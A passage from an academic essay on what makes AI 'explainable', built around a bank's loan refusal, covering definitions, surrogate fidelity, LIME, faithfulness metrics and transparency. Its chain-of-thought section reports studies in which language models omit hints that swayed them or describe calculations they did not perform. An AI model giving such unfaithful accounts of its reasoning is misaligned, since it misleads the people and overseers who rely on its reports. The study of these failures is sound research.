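By contrast, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, however complicated they are, and that people who deny this confuse explaining with understanding.

Erasmus and colleagues draw on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. On the oldest, the deductive-nomological account, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises that include at least one law or law-like statement. The printout explains the bank's refusal of Ruth's application in this way. The premises are the model's parameters, the details of her application and the rule that the bank refuses anyone above 0.30, and the refusal follows from them. The other three accounts explain an event by statistical laws that make it probable, by the causal processes that led to it, or by a mechanism of parts and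 their activities. They apply all four accounts to an 18-layer network that grades breast tissue density in mammograms.

Erasmus and colleagues mainly argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. Someone might explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that magnets attract iron and that there was a magnet nearby. A physicist could replace this with detailed laws of force and motion, and add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The new explanation is harder to follow, but the movement still follows from the premises. They make similar arguments for the other three accounts of explanation, and conclude that a larger network is no less explainable than a small one.

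Understanding is different because it depends partly on the person. Many philosophers hold that understanding a thing requires having an explanation of it. Erasmus and colleagues agree, but point out that a person can have an explanation without understanding it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The engineer interprets the printout when she fits a simple model to the predictions for applications like Ruth's.

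Erasmus and colleagues still require accuracy. In their view, something is an explanation because it "accurately maps onto the world", whether or not anyone finds it helpful. In the bank example, they admit the accurate printout and exclude the letter's false statement. Leue and colleagues' first definition gives almost the reverse result, since it admits the readable letter despite its mistake and excludes the printout, at least for Ruth.

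Others have reached similar conclusions about the printout. Gilpin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a "perfectly complete" explanation of a network can always be given by revealing all its operations and parameters. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the study of networks' inner mechanisms, calls such a description the "straightforward explanation" and describes it as valid but usually not good, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. These works differ from a definition like Markus and colleagues' on whether a bad explanation is enough to make a system explainable.

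In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), Prasetya objects that Erasmus and colleagues overlooked an influential fifth account of scientific explanation, on which explaining means unifying facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns of argument. Prasetya maintains that on this account, complexity can make a thing less explainable. Erasmus and Brunet replied that neural networks are explainable in a way that should also satisfy unificationists, and that interpretation methods can help provide the unification. This dispute is about what scientific explanation is, and it leaves the permissive view intact on the four original accounts.

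In practice, the permissive view may make the word "explainable" useless to the people who ask for explainable AI. If the printout is enough, every bank with a working model has an explainable system. Erasmus and colleagues themselves reject an even more permissive theory, on which explanations are physical things in the world and a network is explainable simply because it exists. They argue that people who call for explainable AI are not asking for that. Ruth could make the same objection to the printout. Erasmus and colleagues would reply that she should ask for an interpretable system, meaning one whose explanations somebody can convert into a form she understands.

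### What depends on the choice

The table shows what each definition requires. It lists the "accurate proxy" wording under Guidotti and colleagues, where it originated.

| Definition | Fidelity | Transparency | Understanding | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlender and Köhl | Yes, through "information" and genuine understanding | No | Yes, by a representative of the target group | No |
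| Chazette and colleagues | Only if understanding requires it | No | Yes, by the addressee in a given context | No |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Yes, as an accurate proxy | No | Yes, as comprehensibility | No |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, own definition | Not stated | No | Yes, by a given audience | No |
| Markus and colleagues | Yes, but automatic for an interpretable model | No, but sufficient | Indirectly, through clarity and compactness | No |
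| Leue and colleagues, first definition | No | No | A contribution to it is enough | No |
| Leue and colleagues, revised definition | Yes, with proof | No | A measurable contribution to it | No |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

No definition in the table requires transparency or trustworthiness, so none supports the stricter reading of the necessity claim. Doran and colleagues' idea of "truly explainable" systems would not support it either, since the inner workings of such systems may stay hidden.

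The looser reading holds under more of the definitions. It follows from those that require both fidelity and understanding (Bohlender and Köhl, Guidotti and colleagues, and Markus and colleagues) and from Leue and colleagues' revised definition. It fails under Leue and colleagues' first definition, because an inaccurate explanation can still contribute to understanding, and under the permissive view, which would call a model explainable even if nobody could follow it and nobody should rely on it.

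The choice would matter a great deal if a contract or regulation required the bank's system to be "explainable" without defining the term. The bank would already comply under the permissive view. Under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, it would need a way to produce explanations that typical applicants understand, and Leue and colleagues' revised definition would also require proofs and measurements. Standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE have their own wordings.

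At least part of this dispute is verbal, because it disappears when the two sides stop using the word "explainable". Bohlender and Köhl could agree with Erasmus and colleagues that the printout is accurate, that Ruth cannot follow it, and that she needs something she can follow. They would differ only over the name of the missing quality, which Bohlender and Köhl would call explainability and Erasmus and colleagues would call interpretability.

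In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) criticize researchers for switching between technical and everyday senses of "explanation", and so building systems that satisfy a definition without giving people what they need. After a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, its developer wants to know how it interpreted its inputs, its passenger wants to know what it was trying to do, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. A system could explain the crash in a technical sense without answering any of these questions. Designers cannot rely on complaints to reveal the problem. The paper cites a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Langer in which people were satisfied with empty statements that had the form of an explanation.

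Other parts of the dispute remain even when the words are changed. Sheredos, writing about explanation in philosophy, argues that once people have clarified what they mean by the word, they can turn to the real task of working out the norms for successful explanations. The definitions above imply different norms for the bank. A letter that gives Ruth only the two largest factors falls short on Markus and colleagues' completeness condition, but would count as faithful under the definition in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. Leue and colleagues would require the bank to prove the letter correct and test whether it helps, while Guidotti and colleagues would not.

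## Whether an explanation must match the model

Five of these eight definitions require fidelity, but most of them do not say how much of it an explanation needs. The surrogate tree is a good place to start, because its fidelity is easy to measure. If f is the bank's model, g is the surrogate and n is the number of applications, then

fidelity = (number of applications on which g and f give the same decision) / n

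Suppose the bank tests its tree on 1,000 new applicants, of whom the model refuses 100. The tree agrees with the model on 920 of them, so its fidelity is 92 per cent. But all 80 disagreements are over refused applicants, to whom the tree would have given a loan. The tree therefore agrees with the model on only 20 of the 100 refused applicants, which makes its fidelity 20 per cent for the people to whom the bank owes an explanation.

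The tree's 92 per cent fidelity is even less impressive given that a "tree" with no branches, which lends to everyone, scores 90 per cent. An auditor who relied on the real tree would think that the bank refuses 2 per cent of applicants, when it refuses 10 per cent. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases it covers, and what is being explained should determine those cases.

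### The same answers by another route

A surrogate that makes the same decisions as the model may still reach them in a different way. Another bank's model might refuse everyone earning under 20,000 and use no other information. If all past applicants below that income rented and all the others owned their homes, a tree that checks only for renting would match the model on every past case. An auditor relying on the tree would wrongly conclude that the bank penalises applicants for renting. The engineer could expose the mistake by testing both on an invented applicant who earns 15,000 and owns a house, whom the model would refuse and the tree would accept.

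Invented cases do not always expose a false explanation, because two procedures can give the same answer to every question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe an example from research on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, its internal activity included something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") as well as features that calculate sums. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method also gives 95, so comparing answers could not show that the description was false.

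Whether an explanation must match the model's inner workings depends on what someone wants explained. Ruth wants to know what would have changed the decision, so her explanation only needs to match the model's outputs on applications like hers. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know how it works inside.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations purely by the model's behaviour. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B read a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers a function could return. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. "The names misled it" is therefore a faithful explanation of what the model does, though it doesn't explain what happens inside the network.

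### How LIME trades fidelity for simplicity

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, state exactly how LIME balances local faithfulness against simplicity. To explain the model's prediction for an application x, LIME looks among simple models g for the one that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The term L measures how unfaithful g is in the neighbourhood of x. It adds up the surrogate's squared errors on the altered copies z of the application, weighted by closeness:

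L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. (In the original formula, g works on a simplified version of each copy, such as a list of which words a text contains.) With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of about 0.78, and one at distance 2 has a weight of about 0.02. If the surrogate's prediction is off by 0.05 on the near copy, this adds roughly 0.002 to the loss. An error six times as large, 0.30, on the distant copy adds slightly less.

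The other term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues made it a strict limit by setting the penalty to zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and to infinity if it uses more. With K = 3, LIME picks the most faithful explanation it can find that uses no more than three features, even if one with ten would match the model far better.

LIME always selects the best available surrogate, so it produces an explanation even when no short formula fits the model well near x. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They also note that the simplified inputs may be too crude. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, a list of the image regions that mattered cannot explain the label. They suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies and showing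 the estimate to the user. A bank could include this estimate in every letter. The estimate would itself be uncertain, because LIME draws its copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

Even so, a locally faithful explanation can reveal faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. A plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as a list of theological terms, would have hidden this fault.

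### Tests of fidelity that disagree

Surrogates are the simple case, since a surrogate gives predictions that anyone can compare with the model's. A list of important features gives none, so researchers have had to invent other tests, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these tests can contradict one another. They compare three, where s is the model's score for the decision it made:

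- **Infidelity** checks whether the attributions predict how the score changes when the inputs change. If φ holds the attributions and I is a change to the input x, infidelity is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** keeps only the features that the explanation names and measures how far the score falls. Lower is better, because a small fall means that those features were enough.
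- **Comprehensiveness** removes the named features and measures how far the score falls. Higher is better, because a large fall means that the decision depended on them.

Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations that give the features different attributions, and use the two highest-ranked features for the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests.

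| Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The top one perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but comes last on the other two tests. This can happen because the features interact. Removing feature 1 from the full set lowers the score by 12 points, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1.

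Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests check different claims, rather than that two of them are faulty. "Your loan size and your short time in the job" could mean that the refusal depended on these facts, or that these facts alone were enough for a refusal. Both readings are natural, and the list does not make clear which one the bank intends. Fidelity requires the explanation to be accurate, but someone first has to decide what it claims.

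They propose three kinds of grounds for deciding: the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purposes of that disclosure. Their example is a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo designed for choosing the reasons to give in a refusal notice. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to work out how much each factor contributed to the difference in their scores. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone near the borderline for approval, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short of approval, not why they scored lower than an outstanding applicant.

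It is less clear how an explanation should treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4 points. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it. Ranking factors by how much the score would change if each were corrected alone would avoid this problem, but it fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one then changes nothing, so neither fault gets any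 weight.

Whether an explanation is faithful may depend on the question it is supposed to answer. But some explanations are wrong whatever their purpose. The letter said Ruth's long credit history counted against her, when it actually counted in her favor.

### The reasons language models give

Language models make the problem harder because they can produce explanations of their own decisions. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. If the bank used such a model to assess applications, its chain of thought might be as easy to understand as a loan officer's notes, and people would be tempted to treat it as a record of how the model decided.

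Barez and colleagues argue that an unverified chain of thought is not enough to explain a model. The November 2026 revision of their paper defines explainability as the feasibility of obtaining faithful explanations, so fidelity is necessary. Experiments can measure how often a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful, but they cannot settle whether this definition is right.

Barez and colleagues list four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on some unstated motive. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness is an odd criterion, since if the bank's model refused Ruth because of a fallacy, a faithful account would have to include the fallacy. Barez and colleagues partly concede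 this in the revision, where they say that soundness is not strictly required because a model may itself reason badly, but they still call the criteria "jointly necessary".

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Since nothing else in the question changed, they infer that the hint caused the switch, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

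According to Barez and colleagues, an experiment by Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for the next question too. This lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In a later experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran over 9,000 test cases with embedded hints and also found that models systematically underreported them.

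Models can also leave out steps that nobody planted. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next line without comment and gets the right answer. Following the written steps would have given a different result, so the model must have done something the text does not record.

Barez and colleagues suspect that the cause lies partly in how these models work. A language model processes information along many paths at once, but a text presents one step after another, so a short text will always leave some paths out. For example, the model may retrieve √144 as a familiar fact while also calculating it. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought, the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for this account comes from small models.

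Many researchers nevertheless rely on a model's chain of thought. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In 21.7 per cent, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

### Faithful without mentioning the hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives the most direct reply, arguing that the hint experiments count incomplete accounts as unfaithful ones. Any readable account has to leave things out, so failing to mention a hint does not show that what the model wrote is false.

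They began by repeating the usual experiment on three small models, with three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. The hint was either a professor's recommendation, hidden formatting that revealed an answer, or black squares that marked it. By the standard test, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. They then ran other tests on the same chains of thought. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the text must have contributed to it. More than 20 per cent passed this test in many settings, and 60 per cent did in one. With larger models, the share reached 72 per cent.

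They also separated two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought that the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but inserted the chain of thought that the model had written under its influence. In symbols, where p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question, c is the chain of thought, and the subscript h marks the versions with a hint:

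direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three models and all three sets of questions, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect. So even a chain of thought that never mentioned the professor carried some of the hint's influence to the answer, which means it was not merely a rationalization produced after the answer was settled.

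This is good evidence that the text is part of the process, but weaker evidence that it describes the process. Suppose Ruth's file contains a note that the branch manager would prefer to refuse her. The model reads the note, writes three paragraphs about the size of her loan, and refuses her because of those paragraphs. But if it would have written three favourable paragraphs without the note, Ruth has not learned why she was refused.

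Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 answers to each question and estimated the probability that a model would mention the hint in at least one of a given number of chains of thought. With the professor's hint and 16 chains of thought, this probability was close to 90 per cent for Gemma-3-4B but below 50 per cent for the other two small models. Extra attempts made little difference for the other kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the models had been leaving the hint out for lack of room.

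The rise is less impressive than it looks. If each chain of thought had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. An applicant receives only one letter, so the chance of a mention in a single attempt matters more. The flat results for the other hints could mean that the models almost never mention them. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the difference between kinds of hint is evidence against random luck, but they accept that their measure cannot determine whether luck was responsible in any single case.

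Their automated judge was also unreliable at spotting mentions of the hint, with 36 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall. They repeated the comparison using only chains of thought that contained no word of the hint, and the findings held.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not say that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept in their revision that a chain of thought need not report every internal computation, and they describe one that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false". They also accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The two sides still disagree mainly about how to describe an account that is accurate in what it includes but omits something that changed the answer.

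### Results from 2026

Later experiments have made the earlier percentages seem less certain. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in the earlier experiment. It suggests three reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and its judge counted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the answers affected by a hint did not acknowledge it.

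Measured faithfulness can depend heavily on the method used to judge it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The overall rate of faithfulness ranged from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and for one type of hint the methods were 43.4 percentage points apart. The methods also ranked the models differently. One method looked only for words that referred to the hint, so it would count "the professor says C, but I will ignore that" as an admission of using the hint.

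The faithfulness of stated reasoning also depends on the model and the task. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but also evidence that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning affect what follows, and connects the causal role of the text to the difficulty of the task. The bank might therefore have less reason to rely on the chain of thought in easy cases, where the model can decide from the figures with little reasoning.

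A correct answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between the two. However, one of its measures of unfaithfulness rose with the model's uncertainty about the final answer in every model and dataset tested, though the correlation varied widely, from 0.33 to 0.80. If this holds for lending, the stated reasons would be least reliable for borderline applicants, who have the most use for them.

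Information taken from a network's internal activity, rather than from its words, is not automatically an explanation of what the network does. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool for reading this activity. They gave another AI system a transcript of the model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never an explicit statement that one caused the other. In the outputs of one tool, such a statement appeared for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that did alter the behaviour. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained a hidden quirk into a model, so the result may not hold for every use.

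### Explaining something other than the model

The basic argument that fidelity is necessary is that an explanation of the bank's model is supposed to be about that model. This argument does not depend on any of the percentages above. An auditor who studies an unfaithful surrogate tree learns only about the tree. Similarly, if a chain of thought describes reasoning that never took place, the reader learns how somebody might have reached the decision, but not how the model did.

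The philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished potential explanations from true ones. A potential explanation would explain the event if its premises were true, and a true explanation is a potential explanation whose premises are true. "We refused you because of your long credit history" is a potential explanation of the decision to refuse Ruth, because a model could work that way. But it does not explain why this model refused her, because her long history lowered her risk score.

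Barez and colleagues describe an opposing view, that an unfaithful account may be good enough. Suppose a medical model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook knowledge. The account helps a doctor check the diagnosis because it explains why the patient probably has the disease, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The doctor may be content with that until there is an unusual patient for whom the copied answer is wrong but the textbook justification still sounds convincing.

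Requiring an explanation to match the model perfectly seems too strict, because hardly any opaque model would then be explainable. Rudin (2019) pointed out that a surrogate that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler surrogate has to be wrong somewhere. Rudin concluded that banks, hospitals and courts should use intrinsically interpretable models instead of opaque ones for high-stakes decisions. Other researchers have since tried to prove that complete fidelity and interpretability conflict.

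Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), replies that science has never required strict fidelity. Scientists deliberately use idealisations, which are false assumptions that make a theory simpler. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law helps people understand why a sealed container bursts when it gets too hot. Fleisher, whom Barez and colleagues cite with approval, makes a similar case for explanations of AI. On this view, a simplified and partly false account can help people understand a model without following the same steps as the model.

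Not every falsehood in a model can be excused. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while they let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The assumption made farms look worse and motorways look better, and the designers later removed it. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so the presence of a falsehood cannot be what distinguishes the two.

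A plausible difference is whether the falsehood affects the answer to the question people are asking. Attraction between molecules has little effect on the pressure of an ordinary gas, but the distance nitrogen travels from a road greatly affects how much of the pollution comes from roads, which was what people wanted to know.

This suggests that even an idealised explanation needs some minimum fidelity. It may simplify or distort what makes no difference to the thing it explains, but it must be right about what does make a difference, in the cases to which its target group will apply it. A letter to Ruth can give the two largest factors and omit the rest, but it fails if it reverses the effect of her credit history, because she may act on the error. The tree that was 92 per cent faithful might give a fair idea of whom the bank accepts, but it fails as an explanation of refusals. A chain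 of thought can leave out how the model did its arithmetic, but it must include the manager's note that changed the decision.

How many errors an auditor can tolerate in a surrogate model depends on the stakes and on any legal demand for accurate reasons, and reasonable people may set the limit in different places. They can at least insist that the surrogate match the lending model's decisions more often than a rule that approves every applicant.

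Fidelity is a condition on explanations, so a system that gives a false account of itself may still be explainable by other means. Gemma's own explanation of why it misread the code could not have been relied on, but the researchers found the cause by renaming two inputs. A system is unexplainable for lack of fidelity only if nobody can produce an account of it that meets the minimum standard of fidelity.

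The partly false letter adds to Ruth's understanding only through its two true statements. If those were false as well, she would learn nothing from it about why the model refused her. The letter therefore does not seem to be a counterexample, even though it meets Leue and colleagues' first definition.

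## Whether the inner workings must be visible

A letter to Ruth can meet that minimum standard of fidelity even if she never sees the bank's model, because the letter only has to be right about what made a difference to the bank's refusal. Transparency, which Emamirad and colleagues list as a non-functional property, is more demanding because someone must be able to see and follow how the model works. That can mean several things, and a model may be transparent in one sense but not another.

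### Three levels of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words, such as "applicants whose loan exceeds 30 per cent of their income".
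- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. People understand it well enough to prove, for instance, that it will arrive at a single solution even on new data.

Suppose the bank is choosing between three models. The first is a decision tree with two questions. The second is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But its 5,000 features are combinations that engineers invented, such as the logarithm of income times the number of late payments. The third is a neural network that takes in the application as Ruth filled it in.

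| Model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-question tree | Yes | Yes | Partly: the steps are simple, but the usual procedure can miss the best tree |
| Linear model with 5,000 engineered features | No | Hardly: each weight has a clear role, but few of the features mean anything to a reader | Yes |
| Neural network | Only if it is very small | Its inputs are, but its inner parameters are not | No |

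The tree is the most transparent of the three except in its training, where the linear model is more transparent. A small network can also be easier to follow than the linear model. A network with 20 inputs and one layer of 10 units needs only about 210 multiplications for each applicant, so a person could work through it much faster than the linear model, which needs 5,000. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since large ones can be less transparent than a compact network. Linear models also often need engineered features to match a network's accuracy, so a bank that picks one for its well-understood training may have to give up features that people recognise.

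A model's weights can be misleading even when its features are familiar. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Simulatability may need to be divided into the ability to follow a single decision and the ability to follow the whole model. In a balanced tree with 16,384 endpoints, each applicant's path contains only 14 questions, so Ruth could trace her own in a minute, but the auditor could not take in the whole tree.

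Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) sort 16 current methods by Lipton's levels, but they use "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. Taken literally, this would include the printout of the bank's model, which nobody can follow. Emamirad and colleagues' "transparency" is closer to simulatability and decomposability, because it concerns the computation inside the system rather than how the system was trained.

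### Explaining a system that stays hidden

Doran and colleagues classify systems by what they show the user. An opaque system shows only its output, either because its owner keeps the workings secret or because nobody could follow them. An interpretable system lets users study how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs, for example by comparing the weights in a regression. A comprehensible system adds words, pictures or other symbols to its output, which users can relate to the input. Its mechanism may still be opaque.

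In their example, a doctor usually tells patients what the test results indicate and what the diagnosis is, but not how the tests work. To the patients, the doctor is a comprehensible system with hidden workings. The same doctor can explain the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis to colleagues, and so is more like an interpretable system to them. If the patient has received an explanation, then an explanation does not require transparency to the person who receives it.

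Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through the calculations in a loan officer's brain, so a strict transparency condition would mean that no loan officer has ever explained a refusal. Lipton accepts that people's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable. Reports on university admissions suggest that citing "leadership" or "originality" often disguised discrimination by race or gender. This is a reason to check people's explanations, but it does not show that people never explain their decisions.

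A lender can also give a completely faithful reason while keeping its model secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, consider a company whose rivals could copy its model by submitting invented applications and collecting the answers. The model is a set of rules, and the company refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. If Ruth falls under "loan over 30 per cent of income and less than two years in the job", the lender can tell her that rule and hide the rest.

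Zhong and colleagues also let the company add conditions that are true of the applicant but don't affect the decision, so that each explanation reveals less about the model. In their example, the rule is "income below $5,000" and the explanation is "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". They count this as faithful because the company could have split the rule by age without changing any decision. But an applicant might wait until 21 to reapply and be refused again. The padded explanation is wrong about what affects the decision, so it falls below the minimum standard of fidelity. The unpadded rule avoids this problem, and it is enough to show that applicants don't need to see the model. It does not show that nobody needs to, since the company's engineers can read every rule.

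Doran and colleagues also deny that transparency is enough to make a system explainable. They think rules show how a system decides but not why, and that pictures and labels leave the user to do the reasoning. If a system classifies a photograph as a factory and lists the objects in it, the user still has to make the connection that factories contain such objects. A "truly explainable" system would make that connection itself.

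Their argument works better against the printout than against the two-question tree, because Ruth has almost no reasoning left to do once she has followed the tree to "refuse". The tree does not show why the bank cares about two years in a job, but that is a question about the bank's policy. A ready-made line of reasoning also does not guarantee a true explanation. If the image classifier had recognised the factory by its lighting, a deduction from the machines in the picture would misdescribe how it did so.

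Besold and Uckelman (2018) take a position between these extremes in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. "The algorithm said no" may be the reason for a refusal, but they do not accept it as an explanation because it gives no insight into how the answer came about. In their view, a reason becomes a practical explanation if it is relevant to the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Ruth therefore needs to learn something about how the model reached its decision, but she doesn't need to see the model.

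### What people do with a visible model

Transparency might still be worth requiring if it reliably helped people understand a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 members of the public (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In the first experiment, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with or without the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and those who had a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price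 themselves.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than participants who used an eight-feature model with hidden workings followed theirs. On typical apartments, both groups would have done better if they had copied their model's predictions.

The last apartment was chosen to make the model's prediction too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The second experiment repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical American levels and had the same result.

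In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment, and that people who could work out the model's prediction may have anchored on it. Seeing the weights does not seem harmful in itself, since a one-line warning removed the effect.

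The researchers designed the trap by looking at the weights and noticing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which would have been harder with a hidden model. The same display that distracted the participants helped these experts find a fault, so the value of transparency depends on who is using it.

A later experiment found little effect in either direction. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Some saw graphs of how each feature affected the model's predictions, and others saw nothing of its logic. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 64 per cent of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. Average errors were 108.8 bikes with the graphs and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the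 researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy. They did not test whether people could predict the model's output or spot its mistakes.

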